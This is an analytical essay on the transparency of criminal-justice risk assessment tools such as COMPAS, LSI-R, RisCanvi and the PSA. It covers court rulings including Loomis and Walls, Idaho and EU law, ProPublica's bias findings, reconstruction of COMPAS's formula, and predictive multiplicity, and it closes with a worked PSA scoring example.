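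Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The report had shown him his three scores as bar charts, with a list of 21 questions and his answers. Northpointe withheld the weights and the method of calculation as trade secrets. A defense expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

He mainly argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the lawyers had not fully seen. The US Supreme Court found that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to ordinary pre-sentence reports.

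The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Loomis and the judge had seen the same copy of the assessment. Loomis could check the 21 answers and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

The first reply distinguishes *Gardner*, but it does not answer the complaint, because neither Loomis nor the judge could examine the calculation. The second is right, but only about the answers. The third is the weakest, because facts about Loomis's life could not show that the formula gave one of his answers too much weight. A risk score reflects how people with similar records behaved as a group, so those facts might only be reasons to depart from it.

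The 21 questions may not have been a complete list either. The opinion says they covered "static" factors, mainly criminal history, but also that the scores make limited use of changeable factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse. According to Northpointe's guide, the general recidivism score and the violence score both use more than 21 items. The justices did not ask whether anything was missing, and wrote only that Loomis could check his answers "to the extent that" the assessment depended on them and on public data about his criminal history.

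A better defense of secrecy would be that accuracy can be tested without the weights, by comparing scores with later arrests. The opinion discusses several such tests. A New York study found the recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism there. A 2010 study for the same agency found that the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own population. The justices said they were in no position to judge this research, which left them without firm evidence that the scores were accurate for people like Loomis. They also did not need to apply the usual test for scientific evidence, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

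Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. He believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, whereas the state said that it used one assessment for everybody and then compared men with men and women with women. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not settle this dispute. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate, which benefited defendants too, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The decision leaves open whether the scores violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified differences in treatment, because Loomis had not argued that they did. A complete list of measures would have shown that COMPAS used gender, but deciding between the two accounts would also have required the rule for how it used gender.

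### Limits and warnings after *Loomis*

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but restricted what they could do with it. They may not use a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot be the deciding factor. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment has to state these limits, along with five warnings:

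- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold the weights and the way it determines scores.
- Scores use group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
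- The developers designed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to be cautious, but the judge can't tell from them how much caution is needed. A judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, too low or about right. The court said the warnings would help judges decide how much to rely on a score, but it gave no evidence that they do.

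The warnings also do not mention double counting, which probably occurred in this case. The sentencing judge cited Loomis's history, his record under supervision and his risk scores, and later said that the scores had reinforced his view of the other factors. But the three sample questions reproduced in the opinion cover returns to custody while on parole, new arrests or charges while on probation, and total arrests, so the scores largely reflected what the judge already knew. Requiring judges to cite factors independent of the score does not prevent this, because a judge can cite criminal history as such a factor even when it accounts for most of the score.

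Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction may be hard to apply, since a score that a judge weighs along with other evidence will sometimes change the outcome. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked how the tool worked, and neither side's lawyer could tell them much. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about it, but the court refused over Abrahamson's dissent.

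The court upheld the sentence because the judge had said that it would have been the same without the scores. *Loomis* therefore offers little guidance for cases in which the score made a difference. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. In its brief opposing review, the federal government conceded that some uses of a secret algorithm might violate due process, and gave as examples refusing to show a defendant the facts that went into the score and building the score into a formula for the sentence (quoted in Deeks, *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

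### Access to the answers in Kansas

*State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas Court of Appeals case, has features of both examples. John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing guidelines called for probation. He scored as high risk and high needs on the LSI-R, an assessment typically used to guide treatment. The rating mattered because Kansas law allows a judge to place people under community corrections, instead of the court's own probation officers, only if they score at moderate risk or above on the LSI-R.

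Walls found the rating hard to believe. He said that he had no problem with alcohol or drugs and that his previous offenses were all nonviolent misdemeanors. His lawyer asked for the assessment but received only the cover page, which showed scores for general areas. The judge refused to order further disclosure. State law entitled the defense to "diagnostic reports", but the judge thought that only a medical provider could produce one.

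The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence on two grounds. The defense had a statutory right to see the pre-sentence report, which included the LSI-R. The law also required the judge to use the LSI-R, so withholding it deprived Walls of a fair chance to challenge the information that determined how the state would supervise him. The court ordered that he receive the questions, the answers and the number of points for each question.

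The points let Walls check more of his score than Loomis could. If the total is their sum, he can add them up to verify it and see which answers raised it. He can then estimate how correcting an answer would change the total, at least where he knows how many points the right answer carries.

*Walls* does not reject *Loomis*, although the two defendants had opposite results. Loomis already had the questions and answers, which were most of what Walls requested. Walls had not requested proprietary material, and the Kansas order excluded it. The Kansas court's opinion is unpublished, so it has little force as precedent. Both courts accepted that a defendant should be able to check the recorded facts, but neither gave defendants a right to a vendor's secret formula.

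### Idaho's statute on pretrial tools

Idaho's legislature has gone much further than either court. *Idaho Code § 19-1910* lets the public inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that a builder used to create or validate a pretrial risk assessment tool. When a court considers a score, or an expert witness relies on one, the parties can review all the calculations and data behind it. According to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), the law was the first of its kind in any state, took effect on July 1, 2019, and prevents vendors from using trade secrecy as a defense.

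| | Questions and answers | Points or calculation | Data behind the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, sentencing in Wisconsin | 21 questions with answers | Withheld | Not disclosed to the defendant |
| *Walls*, probation in Kansas | All | Points for each question | Not requested |
| Idaho statute, pretrial decisions | All | All | Open to the public |

This law would let a defendant with Rodríguez's problem show the effect of a wrong answer, because it gives him the right to review the calculations. It also lets outsiders check whether a list of measures is complete, since they can see how the builder made the tool.

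The statute does not require a tool to be fair. In Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the bill's sponsor recalls that the original version would have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected groups before anyone used it. That requirement drew the most resistance, and the sponsor writes that users of the tools practically admitted the tools were likely to be biased. Legislators were more willing to open the tools to inspection than to set a standard for them.

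The Idaho statute's other main limit is that it covers only pretrial tools. Idaho also requires many pre-sentence reports to include recidivism rates for people at low, moderate and high risk, but a defendant could have a right to see every step behind a bail score and no equivalent right under the statute for an assessment used at sentencing.

Since January 1, 2025, Idaho's courts have considered only approved pretrial tools. In its order *In re* (2024), the Idaho Supreme Court names two that it regards as validated nationally, the PSA and a tool from Virginia. The PSA's formula was already public. A court that chooses a tool with a public formula avoids most disputes about trade secrets.

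### Deeks's case for demanding more

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that judges should demand explanations instead of waiting for legislatures or companies to act. She gives five reasons they might do so. Judges often have a legal duty to give reasons for a sentence, and they can't easily justify using a score they don't understand. They are responsible for accuracy and fairness. Courts lose credibility if they use unreliable sources. A judge may fear reversal on appeal, and defense lawyers may ask for an explanation to mount a challenge.

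The duty to give reasons is the strongest of these arguments. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* reaches a similar conclusion from the ordinary rule that judges must explain how they arrived at a sentence. The fear of reversal is less persuasive after *Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence because the judge said the score had made no difference. A judge who says the same can use a poorly understood score with little risk of reversal.

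Deeks expects courts to work out the details case by case. Judges may want to know how the whole model works and how well it performs, while a defendant needs an explanation of his or her own score. Both might benefit from running altered records through the tool. To handle trade secrecy claims, she suggests orders that let the defense see the material but forbid the defense to share it. Another option is a second model that imitates the secret one.

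The imitation model is a less attractive remedy than a protective order because it may rely on different measures from the real tool, the flaw that Rudin identified, and leave a defendant contesting reasons that the tool never used. A protective order gives the defense the actual formula, but judges have not always granted one. The New York Times essay describes a California case in which the defense offered to accept such an order to examine DNA analysis software, and the court still refused to make the developer hand over the code.

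Deeks acknowledges that rules made case by case are less predictable than a statute, but thinks they can adapt better to new technology and to the needs of each setting. For risk scores, legislation works better. Most of these tools are short formulas, so deciding what to disclose is not technically difficult, and Idaho did so for pretrial tools in a single law. The defendant in *Walls* obtained the questions, answers and points for one case, after an appeal. Deeks's case-by-case approach is more useful for learned models and language models, where nobody yet knows which form of explanation a court should require.

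### The European ruling on meaningful information

In the European Union, the most detailed court ruling on what an explanation must contain came from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer wanted to know what this right meant in practice.

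An explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that people can understand which of their data it used. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), adds that handing over a complex formula is not enough, and suggests that a company might meet the standard by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

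A list of measures would fall short of this standard because it shows which data the company used but not how. Publishing the weights could also fall short if the customer could not understand them. The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, so it will help a person with a disputed entry in their record only if the company explains the effect of that entry.

The ruling also treats trade secrets differently from *Loomis*. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a company that considers the information secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which reviews it and decides how much the person can see. In the Wisconsin case, Northpointe kept its weights from the judges as well as the defendant.

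Most European defendants cannot rely on this ruling, because the GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to investigate, prosecute or punish crime. The 2016 Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, through national laws. It prohibits harmful decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the law authorizes them and provides safeguards such as human intervention. This prohibition probably does not cover a judge who reads a score and then chooses a sentence. The directive also lets people ask for the data held about them, subject to restrictions, but its right of access does not mention the logic of an automated decision.

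The EU's AI Act is likely to narrow that gap. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of its main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The explanation need not include the system's weights, and EU or national law can make exceptions to the right.

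Defendants may have to wait for the right in Article 86. The Act's duties for high-risk systems on this list were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A defendant might argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties. But the right covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so it is safer to assume that it will be of little use before December 2027.

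## What a list of measures leaves hidden

Suppose that two counties use different risk assessment tools and that each publishes a complete and true list of measures. The lists are identical. Both tools take in whether the defendant is under 25, the number of prior arrests, and whether the defendant is unemployed. The counties keep the points secret:

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 3 | 1 |
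| Each prior arrest, up to three | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployed | 1 | 3 |

Both tools rate anyone with 3 points or more as high risk. An employed 22-year-old with no arrests gets 3 points from Tool A but only 1 from Tool B, so only Tool A rates them as high risk. The results are reversed for an unemployed 40-year-old with no arrests. Neither defendant could tell from the list of measures which county would rate them as high risk.

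If three or more arrests count as one category, the two tools classify 12 of the 16 possible combinations of measures alike. Both rate anyone with three or more arrests as high risk. They disagree only about people with at most one arrest who are either young and employed or older and unemployed. In this example, then, defendants with short records most need to see the points.

### Weights, directions and combinations

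Most readers would guess that youth, arrests and unemployment all raise a risk score. Such guesses are less reliable for measures that record progress. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has 43 measures, 23 of which can change during a sentence, such as level of education. When Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, they required that progress on any measure never raise the score. Without such a rule, a model can learn from past records to raise the score for progress, for example because staff steered the prisoners they worried about most into courses.

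The effect of one measure can also depend on another. Toy Models A and B from the earlier sections have the same list of measures, but a prior arrest raises the risk only for people under 25 in Model A and for everyone in Model B. A tool with three yes/no measures can assign eight unrelated scores, one for each combination. With 25 such measures there are more than 33 million combinations, and the list places no limit on how the scores vary among them.

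Such combinations can hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard imagine a lender whose model approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more heavily in favor of the other. Comparing approvals would not reveal this. Similarly, a defendant who sees sex on a risk tool's list of measures cannot tell whether sex adds a fixed number of points or changes how much unemployment counts.

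### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

For COMPAS, Northpointe discloses more than a list of measures. The violence formula in the first section also shows whether each measure raises or lowers the score, but not its weight. The general recidivism score uses the same measures of work and education and the same two measures of age, but replaces violence and noncompliance with criminal involvement and substance abuse.

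For *Machine Bias*, Angwin and colleagues studied Broward County, Florida. They obtained scores for over 7,000 people whom police there had arrested in 2013 or 2014, then looked up who faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, 61 percent did, counting offenses as minor as driving with an expired license. Only 20 percent of those it predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

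*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were right about equally often for white defendants (59 percent) and Black defendants (63 percent), but that its mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants.

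Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, and so did outside researchers, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Much of the argument comes down to arithmetic. Take two groups of 100 people, and suppose that 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second will reoffend. A tool rates 50 people in the first group as high risk and is right about 30 of them. It rates 30 people in the second group as high risk and is right about 18. In both groups, 60 percent of the high ratings are right, and the tool catches 60 percent of the people who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 harmless people in the first group, or 40 percent, and only 12 of the 70 in the second, or 17 percent. In general,

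$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot c$$

where $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend, $v$ is the share of high ratings that are right, and $c$ is the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. If $p$ differs between groups, an imperfect tool cannot have the same $v$, the same $c$ and the same false positive rate in both.

Both sides could therefore be right about their numbers. A judge reading a high score has reason to care how often high scores are right, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has reason to care about false positives. Neither figure appears in a list of measures or a full set of weights, because calculating either one requires records of what people did afterward.

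*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica's journalists had assembled their data, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The journalists also conceded, in their *Technical Response to Northpointe*, an error affecting four of 10,985 defendants, but correcting it would not have changed the results. Outsiders could find ProPublica's mistakes because it had published its data and code, but they could not check Northpointe's formula in the same way.

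### Rebuilding the formula from the scores

The journalists made one further claim that did depend on the formula, because they had to assume something about how COMPAS uses age. They compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later offending, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score for any crime and 77 percent more likely to get one for violent crime.

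Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the Broward data to work out what COMPAS does with age. They studied the raw scores, before the software converts them to ranks from 1 to 10, and assumed that each score is a sum:

$$s=f(\text{age})+g(\text{age at first arrest})+\sum_j h_j$$

The terms $h_j$ stand for everything else, such as criminal history and work, and none can be negative. Northpointe's printed formula is the special case in which $f$ and $g$ are straight lines.

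At any age, the lowest possible score then belongs to someone who was first arrested at that age and whose other answers are all as favorable as they can be. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a graph of scores against age shows how much age contributes to the score. Under the printed formula, that edge would be a straight line.

The edge was bent because each extra year of age lowered the scores less as people got older. The violence score fell by about 0.205 points a year up to the age of 22, by 0.070 from then to about 35, by 0.040 to about 48 and by 0.026 after that. The general score fell by 0.056 points a year until 33, by 0.033 until about 50 and by 0.021 thereafter. Aging from 18 to 22 lowers the violence score by 0.78 points, while aging from 50 to 70 lowers it by only 0.52. A reader of the printed formula would expect those 20 years to lower the score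 five times as much as the four.

The evidence for the bend is incomplete because Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse. They therefore could not check that the people along the edge had the best possible answers to those questions. If few older defendants had the best possible answers about work, the edge would flatten with age even under a straight-line formula. The researchers also fitted the curves to only 92 people for the violence score and 100 for the general score.

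Northpointe's reply makes the bend in the age term more credible. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who called the printed formula a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that suitable transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker answered, "It is an equation!" They took the reply to mean that COMPAS may transform age, which seems a fair reading. COMPAS is probably still a short sum, but with curves where the guide shows straight lines. Although Northpointe had published the measures, their directions and an equation, readers could still be badly wrong about how much a year of age matters.

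Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues noted in reply that defendants do not have this access, and reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

The findings on criminal history are weaker than those on age. After subtracting the age curve from the general score, Rudin and colleagues found that the criminal involvement questions explained little of the remainder, and concluded that the score depended only weakly on them. Jackson and Mendoza objected that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. A recount using arrests showed a somewhat clearer pattern. An entry such as "criminal history" may not show whether a tool counts arrests or charges, which someone with one arrest and five charges would want to know.

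### Race and unexpectedly low scores

Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's result that race helps to predict COMPAS scores, but disagreed about the reason. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands, so its analysis treated people years apart as the same age, even though COMPAS scores fall steeply with age among young adults. Black defendants in the data were also younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 against 33, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). If they were also younger within each band, ProPublica's method would have attributed to race some of the points that COMPAS had given for youth.

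To test this, Rudin and colleagues removed the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562 points. Three other methods gave similarly small improvements. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

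A small improvement in prediction can be consistent with a noticeable gap between groups. If half the defendants in the data were Black, a fall in error of that size would be consistent with an average difference of about 0.2 points between Black and other defendants, roughly the difference that four years of age makes for defendants under 33. The gap might come from the questions about work, education and drugs, which the researchers could not see. Their result is good evidence against ProPublica's larger figures, but it does not show that the remaining gap is negligible.

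Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low violence scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but had the lowest possible score, 1. They suspected that someone had entered the wrong answers or left out part of the record, but they could not check. A low weight on criminal history would have the same effect, and their own analysis suggests that the weight is low. The 51-year-old in Northpointe's guide also has a low violence score despite his record. Someone would need both the weights and the recorded answers to tell whether a particular low score was a mistake.

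Even so, mistakes are probably common. With an error rate of 1 percent, about three in four questionnaires with 137 answers would contain at least one error, if errors are independent. Rudin and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic when they warned that this rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire with more than 100 questions. Most of the answers also do not affect the risk scores, as equivant insisted in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. About one person in four would have an error in the 28 items used for the violence score, which is still a lot for a score that can influence sentencing.

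### Proxies

A proxy is a measure that carries information about another, as a neighborhood can indicate race. Some developers leave out measures they suspect of being proxies. The Public Safety Assessment omits employment, home address and arrests as well as race and gender, according to *An Uneasy Dance with Data* (2019). The COMPAS questionnaire, by contrast, includes a question about how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage compared with others, which Rudin and colleagues regard as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

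A reader can pick out suspicious entries on a list, but how much a measure reveals about race depends on the population. Even age can lead to a racial gap in errors. The 2018 version of the COMPAS study tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants because more of the Black defendants were young. In a county where both groups had the same age distribution and the same rearrest rate at each age, the rule would produce no gap.

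The published abstract describes the age rule as just as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. That is an overstatement. ProPublica's figures show a gap of about 21 points for COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues had themselves written that COMPAS seemed more unfair than age. They suggested that differences in criminal history might explain the rest of the gap. To measure how much a suspected proxy contributes, an auditor needs people's records, their race, and a way to rerun the tool without that measure. Removing the measure may make the tool less accurate, especially if the measure is age.

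### The event the tool predicts

A list of inputs also leaves out which event the score predicts. A "risk of reoffending" score often predicts arrests, because developers cannot observe crimes that nobody reports or solves. Most people would take the phrase to mean the chance of committing another crime. Suppose that 40 percent of the people on probation in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, and that police catch half of them in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 20 percent and 10 percent. A tool that predicts arrests accurately would rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky on average, although people in both neighborhoods are equally likely to commit a new crime.

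Checking the scores against later arrests would not reveal this, because the same policing distorts both. For this reason, Singh and Castillo object to using rearrest as an outcome, and warn that doing so can reinforce bias when developers train new tools on the results.

Other outcomes are stricter. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) counts only new charges that lead to a conviction, within either six months or two years. RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. Even this is hard to record correctly, because courts are slow and some people go back to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo worked through several rounds with specialists at Catalonia's justice department to turn the legal rules into a program that could separate these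 cases from returns for new crimes. Stricter outcomes reduce the problem but don't remove it, because convictions and prison sentences still depend on what police investigate and how prosecutors and judges act.

### The cut-off and the population

In the two-tool example, raising the cut-off from 3 points to 4 would take both defendants out of the high-risk category under either tool. A cut-off determines how many people a tool wrongly flags for each reoffender it misses. The legal scholar Eaglin argues that such design choices involve judgments about equality and the purpose of punishment, and that no law guides developers in making them.

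Two tools with the same list of measures can produce very different results. Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent returned to prison. It missed 84.3 percent of those who returned and wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of those who did not. A new point score, which could draw on the same 43 measures, missed 17.0 percent and wrongly flagged 43.0 percent. By these figures, RisCanvi flagged about 8 percent of everyone released and the new score about 55 percent. The tools differ in their weights as well as their cut-offs, but a prisoner who had only the list could not tell which kind of tool was in use.

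The list also does not show whose records the developers used. Wang and colleagues built models from records in Broward County and in Kentucky, and found that a model from one place tended to predict less well in the other. They recommend building tools from local records and updating them as patterns of offending change. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, calls for continual retesting as the jail's population changes. A county can keep using the same measures for years while the weights assigned to them go out of date.

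### Equally accurate tools that disagree

Tool A and Tool B could be equally accurate. In a hypothetical county with 1,000 defendants, the tools disagree only about 100 young, employed people and 100 older, unemployed people. In each of these groups, 40 people will reoffend. Tool A flags the first group, so it is right about the 40 people there who will reoffend and the 60 in the second group who will not. Tool B flags the second group and is also right about 100 of the 200. The county can't choose between the tools based on accuracy, but its choice determines how these 200 people are rated.

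This is called predictive multiplicity, when equally accurate models disagree about particular people. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two ways to measure it. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose results would change if the agency switched to any single competitor. In the example, with only two tools, both are 20 percent. Marx and colleagues showed how to calculate both measures exactly for linear models, and found that competing models of recidivism could disagree widely in their predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the work to models that output probabilities and found that competing models of this kind can also give the same person substantially different risks.

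Newer results from Catalonia are more reassuring. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points-based scoring models that performed about equally well and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. Their weights varied considerably, but about 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78, and two models picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved people close to the cut-off.

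Agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on the average agreement between models, based on the models' error rates. For 78 models that each misjudge 35 percent of people, the limit is about 54 percent. Agreement falls that low only if the mistakes are spread evenly over everyone, and the Catalan models mostly misjudged the same people.

The two sets of findings are hard to compare because Marx and colleagues looked for the most conflicting models they could find, while Singh and Castillo looked for fair models and kept the ones they found. Singh and Castillo also required every model to reward progress in prison, which leaves fewer models that could give conflicting predictions. With a wider search, the share of people whose prediction depends on the model could well be higher than their figure of 30 percent, which is already more than 550 of the 1,881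 people in the test.

For those people, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with the single point score described above, this lowers the share of people wrongly flagged from 43.0 to 27.8 percent and raises the share of missed reoffenders from 17.0 to 31.1 percent. In the test group, roughly 200 fewer people are wrongly flagged and 77 more reoffenders are missed. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on the crimes, which these figures do not distinguish.

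Multiplicity would remain hidden even if an agency published its formula. A defendant could follow every step from the recorded answers to a high score without learning that another formula, just as accurate, would have given a low one. Finding that out requires the data the developers used to build the tool.

### Scores that help to produce the outcome

A high score can also change what happens to the person afterward. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested for a drug offense. A tool rates him as high risk, so the judge sentences him to five years in prison instead of probation. Another prisoner extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Soon after his release he kills a man for the gang, so the prediction turns out to be correct, but only because the judge acted on it.

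This can happen in real life only if scores influence sentences and prison makes some people more likely to offend. As evidence for the first condition, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point to *Loomis*, where the judge cited the risk assessment when ruling out probation. For the second, they cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than otherwise similar people who did not. Those comparisons are open to doubt, because judges may have seen signs of danger that were missing from the researchers' records. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not identify a real case like Terrell's, and they claim only that such cases are possible.

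The usual accuracy tests cannot detect the problem. Suppose that a tool assigns high and low scores by tossing a coin, and that judges imprison everyone with a high score and put everyone else on probation. If 30 percent of people reoffend after probation and 40 percent after prison, then in a follow-up study, people with high scores will have reoffended more often. On the accuracy scale where guessing scores 0.5, the tool would score about 0.55. Northpointe reports 0.65 to 0.74 for COMPAS, so an effect of this size could explain some of its apparent accuracy, but not most of it.

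The same process can make a measure look relevant when it was not. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe judges who once wrongly believed that men were more likely to reoffend than women with the same record, and so imprisoned more men. If prison then led some of those men to offend again, a developer studying the records decades later would find that being male predicts reoffending. The developer would list sex as a measure with good statistical support, and the tool would perpetuate the judges' mistake.

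Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that judges without a tool can cause the same harm by acting on their own predictions, but they think a tool at least makes the effect possible to study. They want developers to provide what they call explainability-in-context, an explanation of how scores affect sentences and later offending. An agency could begin by comparing people with the same score who received different treatment. Kentucky might offer such cases. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that judges in different counties there responded differently to the same pretrial scores. The comparison would have to account for other differences between the counties, such as policing and the availability of work.

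## Models simple enough to publish in full

If the two counties with identical lists of measures had also published their points, the employed 22-year-old and the unemployed 40-year-old could each have calculated their own rating. Anyone who has the whole calculation can repeat it, find a mistake in it, or change one answer and see how the score changes. The defendant no longer has to guess at any of this from SHAP values or a counterfactual that the agency picked.

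Publishing a model helps a defendant directly only if the model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow it from inputs to output. Publishing a neural network would still be valuable because experts could rerun it.

### Scoring a defendant by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is public and short. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organization that sets the rules for using the tool, prints its full point system in a leaflet, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The tool uses nine measures to calculate separate scores for missing a court hearing, any new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for violence. Staff fill in the measures from the adult criminal record, according to *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), so they don't need to interview the defendant.

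| Measure | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | | 2 | |
| Current offense is violent | | | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | | | 1 more |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
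| Prior violent convictions | | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |

The first two totals then convert to scores from 1 to 6. For missing court, 0 points give a score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 points give 3, 3 or 4 give 4, 5 or 6 give 5, and 7 give 6. For a new arrest, 0 points give a score of 1, 1 or 2 give 2, 3 or 4 give 3, 5 or 6 give 4, 7 or 8 give 5, and 9 or more give 6. For violence, the court sees only a flag, which appears at 4 or more points.

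Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. The record shows a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction, one missed hearing last year, and no jail or prison sentence. On the scale for new arrests, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 1. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. On the scale for missing court, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 2. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. The violence total is 2, which is too low for a flag.

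The defendant says that a court had already dismissed the pending charge, and that the missed hearing belongs to someone with the same name. A lawyer can work out what each correction would achieve:

| Record | Missing court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 4 points, score 4 | 7 points, score 5 |
| Without the pending charge | 3 points, score 4 | 4 points, score 3 |
| Without the missed hearing | 2 points, score 3 | 6 points, score 4 |
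| Without either | 1 point, score 2 | 3 points, score 3 |

If the judge is mainly worried about a new arrest, the lawyer should address the dismissed charge first. If the judge is more worried that the client won't return to court, the missed hearing matters more, because removing the pending charge alone leaves the score for that risk at 4. The weights would have been misleading here without the conversion table. The new-arrest score has at most 288 possible sets of answers, so a court could print the result for every one.

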